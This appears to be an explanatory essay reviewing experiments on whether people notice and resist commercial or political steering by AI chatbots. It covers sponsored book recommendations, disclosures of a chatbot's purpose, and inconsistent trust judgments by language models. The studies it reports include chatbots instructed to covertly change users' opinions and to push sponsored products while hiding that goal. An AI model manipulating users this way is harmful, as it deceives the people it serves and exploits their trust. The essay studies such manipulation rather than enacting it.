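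Most people noticed no bias in the persuading chatbot. Those who did were usually right about it, and on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When Salvi and colleagues counted people who noticed nothing as scoring zero, the average fell to 17.9%, with 9.5% for the subtle chatbot and 35.1% for the labelled one. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report a similar failure to notice ads in a chatbot's answers, and many of their participants thought the AI had affected their decisions.

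After people learned the truth, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group. Most people had already taken the dollar, so few still had a book to give up. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept a book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, 26 gave it up, or about one in six, compared with about one in 13 in the search group. Some people did act on distrust once they had a reason for it, but most who had chosen a book kept it.

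They may have been right to keep it. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, and people who had talked to the persuading chatbot were about as confident as the search group that their book suited them. The stakes were also low. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet over 60% of participants preferred a dollar to the book. Someone who barely cares which book they get has little reason to study the adviser's motives, and might be more careful when choosing a pension.

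The participants were fairly comfortable with AI. Three-quarters used AI assistants at least a few times a week, and the group's attitudes to AI averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can steer people like them. The people who told Ipsos that ads would lower their trust might have resisted more.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a disclosure that did reduce a chatbot's influence. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to an OpenAI model about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide this goal. All participants read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

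One group saw no notice. A second saw a card saying they would be talking to an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to tell them so. It gave the position the chatbot would argue for and included part of its instructions. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

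Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a notice and by 13.1 points in the group that saw only the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points between these two groups. In the group that learned the chatbot's purpose and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. The increase was at least somewhat smaller in this group for all 60 policies.

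The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label thought they remembered one. A label can matter more when people would otherwise be unsure of the source, as with the written health answers described earlier. The result is awkward for the European Union, whose AI Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the rules should also cover what the system is meant to do.

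People who knew the purpose mentally argued more with the chatbot and found it more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. On seven-point scales, they rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable and supported penalties against it 0.35 points more strongly than people who had seen only the AI label. This fits the institutional view of trust, because the extra information was about what an organisation had told its chatbot to do.

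### Why one disclosure worked better than the other

The labelled chatbot in the bookshop and the purpose card in the political experiment both told people that someone was trying to influence them. The label reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the purpose card halved the chatbot's effect.

Part of the contrast may come from statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. They would have needed nearly 1,200 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.7 points. Their results are compatible with anything from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so we can't conclude that labels don't work.

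The two disclosures look more alike on a common scale. The purpose card had an effect size of 0.25 and the bookshop label about 0.13, with an uncertainty range that easily includes 0.25. But the bookshop chatbot had much more influence to begin with. The label would have had to reduce that influence by about 17 points to halve the chatbot's advantage over the neutral one, and a reduction that large is outside the range the results allow. Low statistical power can therefore explain why the label had no detectable effect, but not why so much of the persuasion remained.

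The timing of the bookshop experiment doesn't explain it either. The researchers tested the labelled chatbot two weeks after the unlabelled one, in the same three days that OpenAI began showing ads. If news of the ads made people warier, the label would have looked more effective than it was.

The wording probably mattered. The bookshop warning told people that the chatbot would promote some products, which shoppers are used to. The purpose card told them that the chatbot was trying to change their minds and had been instructed to hide this, which is a stronger reason for suspicion. The "Sponsored" label also drew attention to one book, although much of the steering was in what the chatbot wrote about the other four. Only 39.9% of the people who saw the labels reported any bias, although the researchers had warned all of them. Some of the rest may have noticed the labels but not considered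 open promotion a form of bias.

The subject may have mattered as much. Someone who distrusts an argument about tax can go back to their earlier opinion, but someone who distrusts a chatbot's description of five unfamiliar novels has no earlier opinion and still has to choose one. After a warning, they could discount the praise for the sponsored book, but they still would not know what the chatbot had left out about the others. If this is right, even a blunt statement of the chatbot's purpose would work less well for shopping than for politics, unless people could also see neutral descriptions.

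Differences in stakes are a weaker explanation, since neither experiment gave people much to lose. It may matter more that the bookshop experiment recorded a choice, while the political experiment recorded a rating. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may not want to admit that it did, so some may have changed their opinions more than their ratings show. A vote or a donation would be a better test of whether they were persuaded.

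An experiment could separate these explanations by using the purpose card in the bookshop and a plain "Sponsored" label in the political conversation. If the card worked equally well in both places, the wording would explain most of the difference.

### Ratings and bets by language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their output might reproduce the same gap between stated trust and choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested this with eight models available in mid-2024. They first asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, most of them from Castelo and colleagues. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The difference tended to be larger for tasks on which people had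 also favoured humans more.

The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half the cases. A model that always chose the better predictor would therefore have bet on the algorithm half the time. In predictions of students' performance, the models bet on it 69.9% of the time. Their choices did not match their ratings, and most of the models often chose a worse algorithm over a better expert.

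This differs from what people did in 2015, when seeing an algorithm's results made them less likely to choose it. The two tests also differed, because the models saw a track record only before betting. A person could reasonably trust doctors more than software in general and still bet on software that had just done better, but that would not justify betting on software that had done worse.

The pattern did not last when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models. The average gap in ratings was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. They also mostly bet on the better predictor, with at most a slight lean towards algorithms. A gap that can disappear within two years of model development is poor evidence about human psychology. The gap matters more to people who ask a chatbot whether to rely on an expert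 or on software, because the answer may depend on which model they use and how they ask.

### Why people's behaviour doesn't match their stated distrust

Much of the distrust may be shallow. Most of those who told the pollsters that ads would lower their trust agreed only "somewhat", and agreeing committed them to nothing. Ipsos (2026) itself warns of a "say-do-gap" between what shoppers tell researchers and how they spend their money. Michel and Siegrist, in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, measured trust and distrust of AI separately. Trust strongly predicted how much people wanted AI to be involved in various tasks, but distrust did not. A person may therefore express distrust of AI in general terms without wanting it to do any less.

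But people do act on distrust when they have a specific reason for it, so shallow distrust can't be the whole explanation. Learning a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on political opinions, and learning about the sponsorship led some people to give up a book they had chosen to keep. A general question about AI may be too vague to predict what someone will do with a particular chatbot that serves a particular interest.

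People may also knowingly use something they distrust because it is useful. In the bookshop, participants rated their experience with every chatbot higher than with the search page, including the chatbot they knew was promoting books. People can also limit the risk by choosing what to use AI for. Michel and Siegrist's participants wanted AI most involved in searching for information, forecasting the weather and programming, and least involved in court judgments, hiring and driving. Total use can therefore keep growing even if people refuse to rely on AI where a mistake would be serious.

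Some people may express their distrust through their political views rather than by refusing to use AI. According to Ipsos, almost three in four Americans think the government should act to prevent AI from causing job losses. InternetUA reports that in a Gallup poll in May 2026, 71% said they would oppose a new AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power station. People may object to a data centre because of its noise or its demand for electricity, so the Gallup poll does not measure trust in advice. Still, someone who uses a chatbot every day could hold all these views without contradiction, much as drivers can want strict rules for carmakers.

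The third explanation, that people don't notice the interest behind the advice, has the best experimental support. Fewer than a quarter of the people steered by the persuading chatbot noticed any bias. In the political experiment, almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI, but they became more resistant only when told about its instructions. Yet the experiment with the labelled chatbot shows that knowing about a commercial interest may not be enough, because people must also recognise how it has affected the advice they are given.

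Distrust of companies has so little effect within a conversation because people don't notice a company's influence on the answers. People who say they distrust AI still start the conversation, probably because they find it useful. These two explanations predict different reactions to advertising. If people mainly fail to notice the influence, proof that a company had paid to change a chatbot's answers should make many users leave or check the answers more carefully. If they mainly value the convenience, most will carry on as before, as they have with social media.
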